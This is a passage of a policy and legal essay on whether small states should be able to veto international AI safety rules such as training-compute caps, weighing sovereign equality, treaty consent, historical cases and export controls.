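# Sovereign equality and small-state vetoes over international AI rules

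## The argument for a small-state veto, in five premises

Sovereign equality is the legal principle that all states have the same standing in international law, whatever their size or power. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, can conclude or reject a treaty just as China can. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, a principle called state consent. Some people want to go further for artificial intelligence and require international AI safety rules to have the agreement of every state they affect. They argue that a right to refuse protects weak and developing countries from rules that the few leading countries write. Opponents reply that one government could then block a measure that protects everyone, including the citizens of small countries.

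The dispute intensified in September 2026. On 12 September the four largest AI developers publicly supported slower development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Nine days later Finland and Norway launched an appeal to governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), these backers want mandatory testing of the most advanced systems and possibly an international body to oversee them.

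Besides the danger of AI itself, many developing countries worry that somebody else will write the rules. Pakistan's foreign minister warned in September that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", one of eleven statements collected in Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). Both concerns came up on 23 November at an AI safety summit that Barbados and the United Nations hosted in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said there that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, wanted every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms (Xinhua, *Guterres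 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The two requests conflict, because a framework strong enough to restrain the leading developers will also rule out something that some country would have done on its own terms.

The power to slow AI down is very unevenly spread. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker for *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. Those governments, above all the United States and China, are the AI powers. A small state here means any state too weak to shape AI rules on its own, so populous countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria count. Most small states belong to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, whose interests often differ.

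### What the rules would control

Developers train an AI system by having computers adjust billions of its internal numbers, step by step, until its answers improve. Training and later use both require processing power, called compute, which comes from advanced chips in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable systems at a given time and usually one of the most expensive to train. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs up to 989 trillion a second. Ten thousand of these chips, running at 40 per cent of that rate, need about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

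A safety measure is an international rule meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as mandatory testing or a limit on training. A training limit is easier to picture, because frontier runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four would ban training above a fixed ceiling, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold spread. The lowest ceiling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit convinced that AI far smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

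A country that is home to major AI suppliers can restrict foreign access to their products without waiting for a treaty. It can use export controls, which are national laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The United States applies such controls to advanced AI chips, most recently in a rule of 19 November 2026. A treaty needs each party's acceptance, but a government can impose export controls alone, even though the buyers who lose access are in other countries.

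### Three ways to refuse

Suppose a hundred states, including the United States and China, negotiate a treaty whose main rule is that no party may allow a training run above 10^25 FLOP on its territory. Inspectors check the large data centres. One of the hundred is a small state with cheap hydropower and a single foreign-owned data centre of 10,000 H100s, and its government dislikes the treaty.

The state can stay out of the treaty. Every state already has this power of exemption, meaning it can remain unbound by a rule that others adopt for themselves. The other ninety-nine go ahead, and their developers obey the cap. How much the treaty loses depends on what the absent state owns. If it had no chips, the others would lose nothing. With 10,000 H100s, it can offer a foreign developer a training run of twice the permitted size in about two months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements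 to Limit Frontier AI*, designs a treaty's exit clause around this danger. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign a training cap while some weaker countries stay outside, and that one outsider then acquires the chips for a run at the limit. Finke argues that signatories should be able to leave on four months' notice, because the fastest builders have put up a frontier data centre in roughly that time. A single state's exemption could therefore lead members to leave the treaty if that state acquires enough chips.

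Staying out also protects the small state less than it might hope. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only parties may own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Export controls keep these chips from non-parties, which can also face sanctions. The hydropower state would have no obligations under the treaty, but it couldn't replace its chips when they wore out. The treaty would therefore be imposed on it, in the sense that it would bear the effects of a rule that it neither accepted nor had a real chance to shape.

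A veto works earlier and does more, because it lets one state stop everyone from adopting a rule. If the hundred have agreed to move only together, the hydropower state's refusal leaves every country without a cap, including the ninety-nine that wanted one. Statehood alone doesn't confer this power. The negotiators, or the founders of an organisation, have to write it into their procedure. It also doesn't prevent separate agreements, so the United States and China could still sign a cap between themselves.

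The last form of refusal, withholding cooperation, comes after the treaty is in force. A state refuses to provide the territory, minerals, data centres or enforcement that a rule needs in order to work. The hydropower state, even if it has ratified the treaty, can turn inspectors away, or pass the required law and never prosecute anyone under it. The cap still applies everywhere else, but nobody can check it in that country. Voting rules can't grant or remove this power, but a state has it only if it possesses something the others need, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo's cobalt. If a poor country without chips or minerals withheld its cooperation, it would have little effect.

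A veto appeals to the weakest states because its value doesn't depend on their assets, as the value of an exemption or of withholding cooperation does. At least within the negotiations, a veto is worth as much to Barbados as to China.

### Voting rules, and the people who say no

Whether a state has a veto depends on how the group decides. Under unanimity, a measure passes only if every member votes for it. Under consensus, it passes if no state formally objects, so silence counts as agreement. Under majority voting, it passes with more than half of the votes or a larger fixed share, such as two thirds. Under weighted voting, each member's vote counts in proportion to something like its population or the money it has paid in.

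Unanimity and consensus both give the hydropower state a veto. If all hundred states vote and a simple majority decides, it needs 49 allies to block the cap; if the bar is two thirds, it needs 33. If votes are weighted by compute, it has almost no influence. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement whose executive council starts with only two members, the United States and China, which may admit others later. A majority can adopt the text of a treaty, but an outvoted state can still decline to join and so avoid being bound, unless it agreed beforehand to accept whatever the majority decides.

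Governments refuse for different reasons, and what the others should do next depends on the reason. A holdout delays agreement to win better terms. The hydropower state might block the cap until it gets a share of the regional pools of AI chips that participants proposed at Bridgetown, and then sign. A spoiler wants the measure to fail, whatever the terms; perhaps the data centre's owner plans to train above the cap and has influence over the government. A principled objector thinks the measure is wrong or that its makers had no right to make it. It might refuse because a council of two could later lower the ceiling without asking anyone else. A clause giving all parties a say in the ceiling might persuade such a government, but more money won't.

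In practice the three are hard to tell apart, because holdouts and spoilers have an incentive to talk like principled objectors. The most reliable test is to make an offer and see how the state responds, but this takes time. Motives can also differ within one cabinet. For example, the finance minister may want chips while the foreign minister wants a seat on the council.

### The five premises

Put at full strength, the argument for a veto runs as follows.

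1. States are legal equals, and no rule binds a state without its consent.
2. Rules that AI powers write predictably burden states that had no part in writing them.
3. A veto lets weak states stop or reshape such rules.
4. No weaker protection does as well.
5. The harm that the veto prevents exceeds the cost of the safety measures that it blocks.

Therefore, international AI safety measures should need the consent of every state that they affect.

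A veto is more than Mottley, the best-known advocate of the small states, has asked for. She told the UN in September that AI needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and an opportunity to shape a rule is less than a power to stop it. The argument's first premise supports only a state's exemption from a rule, so the other four have to justify a veto. The reasoning is roughly that an exemption fails to protect weak states because strong countries' rules still affect them through the chip trade or sanctions.

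The draft by Scher and colleagues gives some idea of how heavy the burden in premise 2 might be. It forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a national university could afford, so inspectors would have to visit far more organizations than the handful of companies at the frontier. Much also depends on where the ceiling on training compute is set. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone may download and adapt, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so new models of that size would be allowed under a cap of 10^25 but not under one of 10^24.

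Small states have a particular stake in this because downloadable models are one of their cheaper ways into AI. The day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel said that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build narrower tools of their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The finding helps both sides. If countries can do well without frontier models, a ceiling on frontier training harms them less than they fear. But they still need the ceiling to leave room for the next generation of open models, and someone has to decide how high to set it.

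Premises 3 and 4 are claims about what works. A veto reshapes a rule only if the other states would rather change the text than give up or negotiate elsewhere. If the United States and China can get most of what they want from a bilateral pact, the hydropower state gains very little by refusing. Premise 4 is easier to refute because it covers every alternative to the veto, such as a bloc of small states voting together or a treaty that guarantees chips to countries outside it. One alternative that protects small states as well and blocks less would be enough to refute it.

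Premise 5 is a comparison, and a little notation shows what it compares. Let p be the chance that a veto stops an oppressive rule and R the harm that the rule would have done. Let q be the chance that the veto stops a useful safety measure and S the harm that the measure would have prevented. The premise holds only if

p × R > q × S.

Defenders of the veto usually emphasize p, which they think is high because powerful states have often written rules to suit themselves, while critics emphasize S. If the catastrophe that a safety measure averts is a thousand times worse than an oppressive rule, the veto must be more than a thousand times as likely to stop the oppressive rule as the useful measure to do more good than harm. The same treaty may also be both useful and oppressive. The hypothetical treaty could save lives everywhere but treat the hydropower state unfairly, and a veto would then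 lose the protection along with the unfairness unless a better draft followed.

The word "affected" in the conclusion determines how many states get a veto. A fishing treaty affects the countries that fish, but a rule against globally catastrophic AI affects every country, if only by making its people safer. Under this argument, such a rule would need the consent of all 193 members of the UN.

### The case for letting a few states act first

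Opponents of the veto argue that if a system trained in one country can do grave harm in all the others, no government can keep its people safe by staying out of a treaty. A government that blocks the cap also decides for its neighbours' people, who never consented to the danger. Under a veto, inaction is the only outcome that needs nobody's agreement, yet it leaves the developers' plans in place, and small states have to live with the results of those plans too.

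Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke, writing in July 2026, puts the American lead at around seven months. A halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next contender arrived, which Scher and colleagues expect to take a couple of years. The two governments could therefore gain useful time before the other 191 had agreed on an agenda.

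Delay also weakens existing rules. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. After two years, a developer working just under a cap of 10^25 FLOP could build what would once have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep ability at the original level, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP over those two years. If any member can delay a revision, the cap could become useless without a single vote against it. This is one reason the draft requires so few governments to agree to a change.

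Supporters of this view can still favor an open coalition. The draft has the coalition expand to include as many countries as possible, with security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements to join. It also leaves existing AI applications available. As a precedent, Finke cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which governments that would normally have resented foreign inspectors let them in because they believed nuclear war was a real prospect.

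The weak spot is the assumption that the capable few will act, and will act for everyone. In September President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). That month his science adviser told the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a leading voice for slowing down, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Washington should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which need no other country's agreement.

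Both sides accept that the United States and China can cap their own developers without permission from Barbados. They disagree about whether the two can then refuse chips to a country that stayed out of their agreement, or press it to admit inspectors. A defender of the veto holds that such measures require that country's consent. Scher and colleagues hold that a halt works only if it extends to every country, so they cannot give up these measures.

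## What sovereign equality and state consent entitle a state to

Premise 1 combines two claims, that states are legal equals and that no rule binds a state without its consent. Jurists have defended both since the eighteenth century. The most famous statement of equality is in *The Law of Nations* (1758), a handbook by the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel. Vattel wrote that "a dwarf is as much a man as a giant" and that a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom.

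Vattel starts from individuals, who he says are equal by nature. Nations consist of people and deal with one another as individuals would if no government stood above them, so nations are equal too, and strength makes no difference to their rights. Each nation judges for itself what its duties require. Other nations can only ask it to act, unless they have what Vattel calls a perfect right, meaning one they may enforce.

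Vattel reached this position partly by disagreeing with the German philosopher Christian Wolff, from whom he took much of his system. Wolff had pictured all nations as members of one great republic, whose laws bound them as a country's laws bind its citizens. Vattel replied that citizens have given up part of their rights to their society, but nations have not. A veto is a power within a shared lawmaking body. Since Vattel's nations have no such body, his small republic can ignore its neighbours' laws but can't stop them from making those laws.

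Vattel limits even the freedom to ignore. Every state has a right to what its preservation requires, so the others may use force against a nation that "directly attacks the welfare and safety of that society". Suppose the hydropower state stays outside the training cap and rents out its data centre for a run of twice the permitted size. Its neighbours could say that the run endangers everyone, and its government could reply, also citing Vattel, that no nation may pass final judgment on another's conduct. Vattel leaves open who decides whether a danger is real, and most disputes between governments over AI would be about that.

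An American court gave the consent claim its classic statement. In 1820 a US revenue cutter seized a slave ship, the *Antelope*, with about 280 captive Africans aboard, and the consuls of Spain and Portugal claimed them as their subjects' property. Chief Justice John Marshall, in *The Antelope* (1825), thought the slave trade contrary to natural law but had to decide whether the law of nations forbade it. "Russia and Geneva have equal rights," he wrote, and inferred that "no one can rightfully impose a rule on another". Each nation could legislate only for itself, so the trade remained lawful for every country that hadn't given it up.

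Spain's refusal only exempted Spanish traders from the ban. The United States and Britain still abolished the slave trade for their own people, without asking Spain first. Marshall also relied on an English judgment about a French slave ship, the *Louis*. France had declined to let British crews search French ships, and the judge, Sir William Scott, held that in peacetime no navy may search another country's ships without a treaty, unless they are pirates. Inspectors under an AI treaty would likewise have no right to search a data centre in a country that hadn't joined.

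The case also shows that exempting a state from a rule can harm people who had no say in the exemption. Marshall considered only the consent of governments, and the captives on the ship had no government to withhold consent for them. Opponents of a veto over AI rules similarly object that it can harm the blocking state's neighbours.

### Brazil at The Hague, 1907

Ruy Barbosa, a Brazilian senator and lawyer, made sovereign equality a cause for weaker states at the Second Hague Peace Conference, which 44 countries attended. The United States, Germany and Britain wanted a permanent international court with 17 judges. Eight great powers and the Netherlands would each appoint one, and eight groups of countries would share the rest, with one judge for all ten South American republics. Carlos Henrique Cardim describes Brazil's counter-proposal in a chapter of Loureiro, Wiesebron and Nagle's *Rui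 Barbosa* (2023). Every state would name one judge and pay that judge's fee. Because a court of about 45 would be unwieldy, the two sides in a dispute could pick a few of its members to hear their case, so a great power would never have to accept a judge it distrusted.

"Sovereignty means equality," Barbosa told the conference. He said that states should have equal representation on any court they share, just as the physicist Lord Kelvin and a poor labourer have the same vote in a British election. This comparison doesn't support a veto, because the labourer can't stop Parliament from passing a bill. Applied to AI negotiations, Barbosa's principle would give Barbados one vote out of 193 but wouldn't settle how large a majority is needed.

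The court never opened. The conference approved a draft constitution for it but couldn't agree on how to choose the judges. *The Times* of London blamed the small states. Barbosa pointed out that an American plan to elect the judges had lost in committee by nine votes to five, and that five of the nine were great powers. Brazil's opposition didn't prevent the great powers from going ahead without it, either. The conference's recommendation left any group of willing countries free to set up the court themselves, and some American supporters urged the eight great powers to do so, but they never did. In 1920 the League of Nations got around the problem by requiring judges of its new court to win a majority both in the Assembly, where all members voted, and in the Council, where the great powers had permanent seats.

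Brazil's sincerity is open to doubt. Janssen (2025), in *Law, Peace and Status*, argues that its call for equality was a strategic response to a struggle over status, and some of what Cardim reports fits this reading. Elihu Root, the US Secretary of State, offered Brazil a judge of its own. The Brazilian foreign minister, the Baron of Rio Branco, would have taken a deal that neither harmed nor offended his country, while Barbosa held out for the principle. So a possible holdout and a possible principled objector were running the same delegation. After the conference, Barbosa told Brazilians in Paris that no state below the eight great powers was greater than theirs, which suggests that he was not a pure egalitarian.

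Mixed motives don't make the principle wrong, and other weak states had their own reasons to adopt it. Foreign armies had recently occupied and administered parts of China after the Boxer crisis of 1899–1901. At The Hague, according to *China's Participation in the Second Hague Conference* (2021), Chinese diplomats influenced multilateral negotiations for the first time and found allies among other weak states in Latin America and Asia. In one document, the Chinese government complained that the conference had listed China as a third-class state. China is now one of the two leading AI powers, and under some proposals it would help decide which AI models everyone else may train.

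### Three kinds of equality

The United Nations Charter of 1945 wrote the principle of sovereign equality into a nearly universal treaty, making it a basis of the organisation under Article 2(1). The Charter does not define the term, but the General Assembly did in its 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration. Under that definition, states are legally equal and have the rights that go with full sovereignty. Their territory and political independence are inviolable, and each may choose its own political, social, economic and cultural system. Each must also respect the legal personality of other states, carry out its obligations in good faith and live in peace with other states.

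Nothing on this list lets a state stop other states from making an agreement. Developing countries wanted the declaration to do more about economic inequality, and they tried and failed to include a right to dispose freely of national wealth and natural resources.

Gerry Simpson, in *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), distinguishes three meanings of sovereign equality, which he calls formal, legislative and existential. Formal equality is equal standing before the law, so a court must give a small state's rights the same weight as a large one's. Legislative equality is an equal part in making the law, which means a state is bound only by what it has accepted and its vote counts as much as any other's. Existential equality is the right to exist as a state and to choose one's own form of government.

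Formal equality requires a judge to apply the existing rules evenhandedly, whoever made them, but it doesn't give a state a veto. If Barbados and the United States both joined a treaty on AI testing and disagreed about its meaning, Barbados could expect equal treatment from a court that both had accepted. But it would have no more power over the treaty's wording than it had in the negotiations.

Existential equality looks more promising. *Of the Rights and Duties of Nations in a State of Peace*, an American law lecture of the 1820s, derives each nation's right "to govern itself as it may think proper" from equality. The hydropower state could therefore claim that its data centre is its own affair. This is a good argument against forced inspections but a poor one against a cap that other countries place on their own developers, because such a cap leaves the hydropower state's institutions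 unchanged. A defender of the veto might reply that a country cut off from AI could keep its constitution and still lose much of its freedom to choose how it lives. But that reply is about dependence on other states' goodwill, which the legal right doesn't cover, so it belongs with the moral argument from domination.

This leaves legislative equality, which has two parts. The first is that a state is bound only by what it has accepted, so it can exempt itself from a rule by not accepting it. The second is that all votes count the same, which gives each state an equal share in the decision. That share doesn't amount to a veto, because most voting rules can count votes equally. If 193 states vote, each has the same influence whether they decide by simple majority, two thirds or unanimity.

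Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that always gives an outcome (counting ties), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Unanimity also treats all voters alike, but it favours "no" over "yes" because adopting a change takes every vote and defeating it takes only one. Sovereign equality concerns the equal treatment of voters, so anyone who wants AI rules to require unanimity needs a separate reason for favouring "no".

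Legislative equality gives small states a strong complaint against unequal vetoes. A small state could fairly object that the two-member council proposed by Scher and colleagues repeats the inequality of the 1907 court with even fewer members. Giving no state a veto would answer this objection as well as giving every state one. States can also accept inequality by treaty, as most did when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has separate classes for nuclear-armed and other countries.

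### How a rule comes to bind a state

The modern law of consent is mostly in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governments negotiated in 1968 and 1969. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that isn't a party to it without that state's consent. Under Article 35, such a state takes on an obligation only if the parties intended the treaty to create it and the state expressly accepts it in writing.

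The rule has protected small states from powerful neighbours. The victors of the First World War put a clause about the customs-free zones around Geneva in the Treaty of Versailles, and France read it as permission to abolish the zones. Switzerland wasn't a party to the treaty. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the clause bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it, and France had to move its customs line back.

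Article 34 covers obligations, but a treaty can hurt an outsider without placing any obligation on it. For example, the parties could promise each other not to sell chips to outsiders. Parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, agreed to stop trading in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and this helped bring nearly every country in. The law of treaties offers no remedy for this kind of harm, so defenders of the veto have a real grievance.

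The *Lotus* case shows how consent can protect both a weak state and a strong state that is harming it. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless France could point to a rule forbidding it. The Permanent Court decided for Turkey in 1927, on its president's casting vote. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, so restrictions on their independence cannot be presumed.

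On this view, the hydropower state may host a very large training run because it has accepted no rule against one. The United States, having accepted no general duty to sell chips, may also refuse to sell them to that state. Both states are using the same freedom, but it benefits the country that makes the chips much more.

Rules can also arise without a treaty. When states follow a practice widely and consistently because they believe the law requires it, the practice becomes customary international law and binds states that never signed anything. Under the persistent objector rule, a state that openly objects while a custom is forming, and keeps objecting, is not bound by it. In 1951 the International Court of Justice accepted that a supposed ten-mile limit for measuring bays couldn't bind Norway, which had always opposed it.

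This is weaker than the freedom Vattel described. He based custom on tacit consent and let a nation leave by declaring that it would no longer follow the practice. Under today's rule, late objections don't count, and a newly independent state is generally bound by existing customs. For a small foreign ministry, the main difficulty may be noticing a new custom in time to object. If governments began to treat pre-release testing of frontier models as a legal duty, a country with six diplomats at the UN might learn about the custom only after it had formed.

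Some rules, called peremptory norms, bind even persistent objectors. They include the prohibitions of genocide and slavery, so the exemption that Marshall upheld for slave traders ended long ago. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention requires that the international community of states "as a whole" recognise such a norm. Some delegates worried that this meant every state, but Mustafa Kamil Yasseen of Iraq, who chaired the drafting committee, explained that a very large majority would be enough and that one state's refusal couldn't block recognition. No rule about AI is close to this status, but it's telling that the drafters rejected a single-state veto when the question came up directly.

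The convention's own adoption is another example. Under Article 9, when a few states draw up a treaty together, all of them must agree to the text, but an international conference adopts a text by two thirds of those voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The Vienna Conference adopted the convention by 79 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. France voted against it because of the provisions on peremptory norms and has never joined, though well over a hundred other states have.

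### Consent under economic pressure

A state's right to refuse a treaty means little if the consequences of refusing are too severe. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. At the conference that adopted the convention, nineteen states, nearly all of them from Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Many were recently independent and still depended on former colonial powers for trade and aid, and military force was no longer their greatest fear.

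Western governments opposed the amendment. They argued that nearly every treaty between a rich country and a poor one involves some economic pressure, so a government that came to regret a treaty could claim coercion to get out of it. The sponsors may well have had enough votes, but they didn't press the amendment to a vote because a convention on treaties would have been worth much less without the main Western powers. Instead, they received a separate declaration, attached to the conference's Final Act, which condemns military, political and economic pressure to make a state conclude a treaty. The declaration has moral and political weight, but Article 52 stayed as it was, and the declaration doesn't void a treaty concluded under such pressure.

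Suppose the United States tells the hydropower state that it will lose its supply of chips and its access to American models unless it joins the training cap and admits inspectors, and the state's government signs. Its consent is valid because Washington threatened only to stop selling, even if refusing would have wrecked the country's hospitals and banks, which by then run on those models. A threat of naval bombardment would have made the treaty void.

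Other parts of international law offer limited help. The Friendly Relations Declaration condemns economic measures that coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights. But in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice declined to treat aid cuts, a 90 per cent reduction in Nicaragua's sugar quota and a trade embargo as breaches of the customary rule against intervention. It did find that the embargo broke a commercial treaty between the two countries. A small state worried about losing AI chips would therefore benefit from a written promise of supply.

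The Western objection in Vienna was partly self-serving, but it also raised a real difficulty. If a seller has no duty to sell, it's hard to say why refusing to sell unless the buyer joins a treaty is coercion, while refusing to sell unless the buyer pays is commerce. One possible test is whether the seller encouraged the buyer's dependence and then exploited it. Another is whether the condition is related to the goods. A demand that chip buyers admit chip inspectors easily passes the second test, and a demand for their votes at the UN fails it. No court has adopted either test for treaties.

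This weakness in the law also affects the proposed remedy. If the United States can press a government into signing a treaty by threatening its chip supply, it can use the same threat to stop that government from casting a veto.

### When the Security Council makes the rules

The most obvious exception to premise 1 is in the UN Charter. The Security Council has fifteen members, and its substantive decisions need nine votes, with none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voting against. All UN members agree under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 these obligations prevail over those in other treaties. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, many smaller countries tried to narrow the permanent members' veto. Tom Connally, a US senator in the American delegation, told them that if they defeated the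 veto, they would have to report at home that they had torn up the Charter, and he ripped up a copy of the draft to make the point.

Action by the Council can lead to the overthrow of a state's government. In 2011 it authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and France, Britain and the United States led an intervention that ended in the regime's overthrow. Existential equality did not protect Libya's rulers once the Council had acted. *The Unequal Equality of Sovereigns (2014)* treats the episode as a sign that the "international community" now claims a default responsibility for the citizens of "irresponsible" states.

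For most of its history the Council dealt with particular conflicts and countries. It began to write general rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Seventeen days later, Resolution 1373 required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists safe haven and freeze their assets. Much of this came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified at the time of the attacks. The Council thus bound every state to provisions that nearly all of them had still been free to decline. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required states to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to maintain export controls on related materials.

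Both resolutions passed unanimously, but the second drew objections beforehand. India was concerned that the Council was assuming legislative powers for the whole international community, and it refused to accept duties from treaties it hadn't signed. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, argued that a body of fifteen states wasn't representative enough to make such law, although it voted in favour after changes to the text. Algeria noted that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate. Supporters answered that a treaty would take years and that a single country with lax laws could supply a terrorist with a weapon. People who want quick international limits on AI now use nearly the same argument.

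The Council could follow this model for AI by finding that uncontrolled training of very advanced systems threatens international peace, and then requiring all states to license large data centres. The hydropower state would be bound even if it objected, whereas the United States and China could each veto the resolution. The only standing procedure that can impose such a rule on all states therefore gives the AI powers the protection that small states are asking for.

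Defenders of premise 1 can say that the Council's decisions rest on consent because every member accepted Article 25 when it joined. This is legally correct but somewhat weak, since most of today's small states joined after 1945, by which time the terms were fixed and staying out of the UN was hardly a serious option. It also creates a problem for the rest of the argument. If agreeing to a procedure counts as consent to whatever the procedure later produces, premise 1 is true but gives no reason to ask every affected state about each new safety measure. If only fresh consent to each rule counts, premise 1 is false as a description of current law.

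### Whether consent is in decline

Nico Krisch, a scholar of international law, gave the best-known account of this tension in *The Decay of Consent* (2014). He focuses on global public goods, such as a stable climate, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. Countries can therefore leave the work to others, and a system that lets every state decline will supply too little. Averting an AI catastrophe would be a good of this kind. Krisch found that treaty law had remained largely consensual, and that governments had done little to give international organisations more power to decide by majority, as many writers had expected. Powerful states had instead gone around treaty law, acting alone or through informal bodies that they controlled.

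The Financial Action Task Force, a club of mostly wealthy governments, sets standards against money laundering. Its recommendations aren't treaties and formally bind nobody. In June 2000 it published a list of fifteen non-member jurisdictions it considered "non-cooperative", including the Bahamas, Dominica, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Banks elsewhere grew wary of doing business with them. The listed governments rewrote their laws, and by 2006 the task force had removed every name from the list. This process broke no rule of consent, but several Caribbean states had adopted legislation they had no part in designing.

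Krisch's finding suggests that insisting on consent in treaties may push powerful states towards methods that give the weak even less say. It also undermines the hope that relaxing consent would bring in fair majority voting, because in practice consent was replaced mostly by hierarchy. Andrew Guzman, in *Against Consent* (2012), nonetheless wants international law to rely less on consent.

Some defenders of consent also claim less for it than premise 1 might suggest. Matthew Lister, in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law* (2011), concedes that a few peremptory norms can be enforced without anyone's agreement. For most other rules, he thinks actual consent is an appropriate source of legitimacy, and a more practical one between states than within a country. There are fewer than two hundred states, so each can be asked to accept a rule, and many can do without a given scheme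 of cooperation. A national government can't ask each of its millions of citizens to accept each law, and citizens can't easily live apart from one another.

Lister's argument is weaker for AI on that last point, because every country needs some rule about systems that could cause a catastrophe everywhere. The conditions that make consent practical are therefore partly missing. His reasoning still fits much of AI policy, including data protection, labour law and the use of models in schools, where one country's choice has little effect on others.

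In *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016), Samantha Besson argues that a democratic state's refusal to consent works as an exception to the authority that a law would otherwise have over it. The exception respects the fact that democratic peoples reasonably disagree. She denies that consent is what makes international law valid or legitimate. A refusal therefore exempts the state that refuses and leaves the law in place for the others.

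Besson's emphasis on democracy raises the question of whose refusal deserves respect. *A political theory of state equality* bases legal equality on respect for the political activity that states make possible, and holds that a political community needn't be democratic or particularly just to deserve that respect. Under this view, an autocrat's refusal to join an AI treaty would count as much as an elected parliament's. This is tolerable if refusing only exempts his own country, but a veto would also let him decide for the citizens of every democracy, who can't vote him out.

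### The other states' right to make treaties

A veto can conflict with sovereign equality, the principle that supposedly supports it. Under Article 6 of the Vienna Convention, every state has the capacity to make treaties. If the hydropower state could stop the cap simply because it was affected, it would be denying ninety-nine equal states the use of that capacity. It would in effect be imposing a rule against agreed caps, contrary to Marshall's maxim that nobody may impose a rule on another.

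Defenders of the veto have two good replies. One is that blocking a treaty imposes nothing on the ninety-nine states, because each can still cap its own developers by national law. That is true, but they wanted a treaty so that each could make its restraint depend on the others', since none may be willing to stop while its rivals continue. A veto would take away that option.

The other reply is stronger. States may not use a treaty to violate other states' rights, so a treaty between two states to invade a third is unlawful however freely they agreed to it. If an AI treaty violated the hydropower state's rights, that state's objection would deserve to prevail. Whether it does so depends on the provision. The ninety-nine may limit their own developers and, unless an existing trade agreement forbids it, promise one another not to sell chips to outsiders. They may not declare that the cap binds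 an outsider, send inspectors into its territory without permission, or bomb its data centre, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

The law partly supports each side in the dispute over Barbados. Other states can refuse to supply it with chips without its consent, but they need its consent to put inspectors on its soil. Using economic pressure to get that consent probably wouldn't invalidate the resulting treaty. If a treaty violates the rights of a state outside it, the normal remedy is to strike down or disregard the offending clause, and the cap on everyone else's developers can remain in force.

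A veto is still legitimate when the other states have agreed to it. Governments often choose to decide by consensus, and a state that accepts such a rule is exercising its freedom to make treaties. A small state may demand consensus as a condition of taking part, but the other states are its equals and are entitled to refuse and make their treaty without that state.

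## How export controls reach states that never agreed to them

According to Premise 2, the AI powers will use their freedom to refuse sales in ways that burden states with no part in the decision. US export controls on AI chips are the clearest test of this, because one government writes rules that govern sales between two other countries.

### A chip made in Taiwan and bound for Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Nvidia is American, but TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the chips, and other Asian firms build them into servers. US law applies to the chips from the moment TSMC finishes them, even if they travel to Johor without entering the United States.

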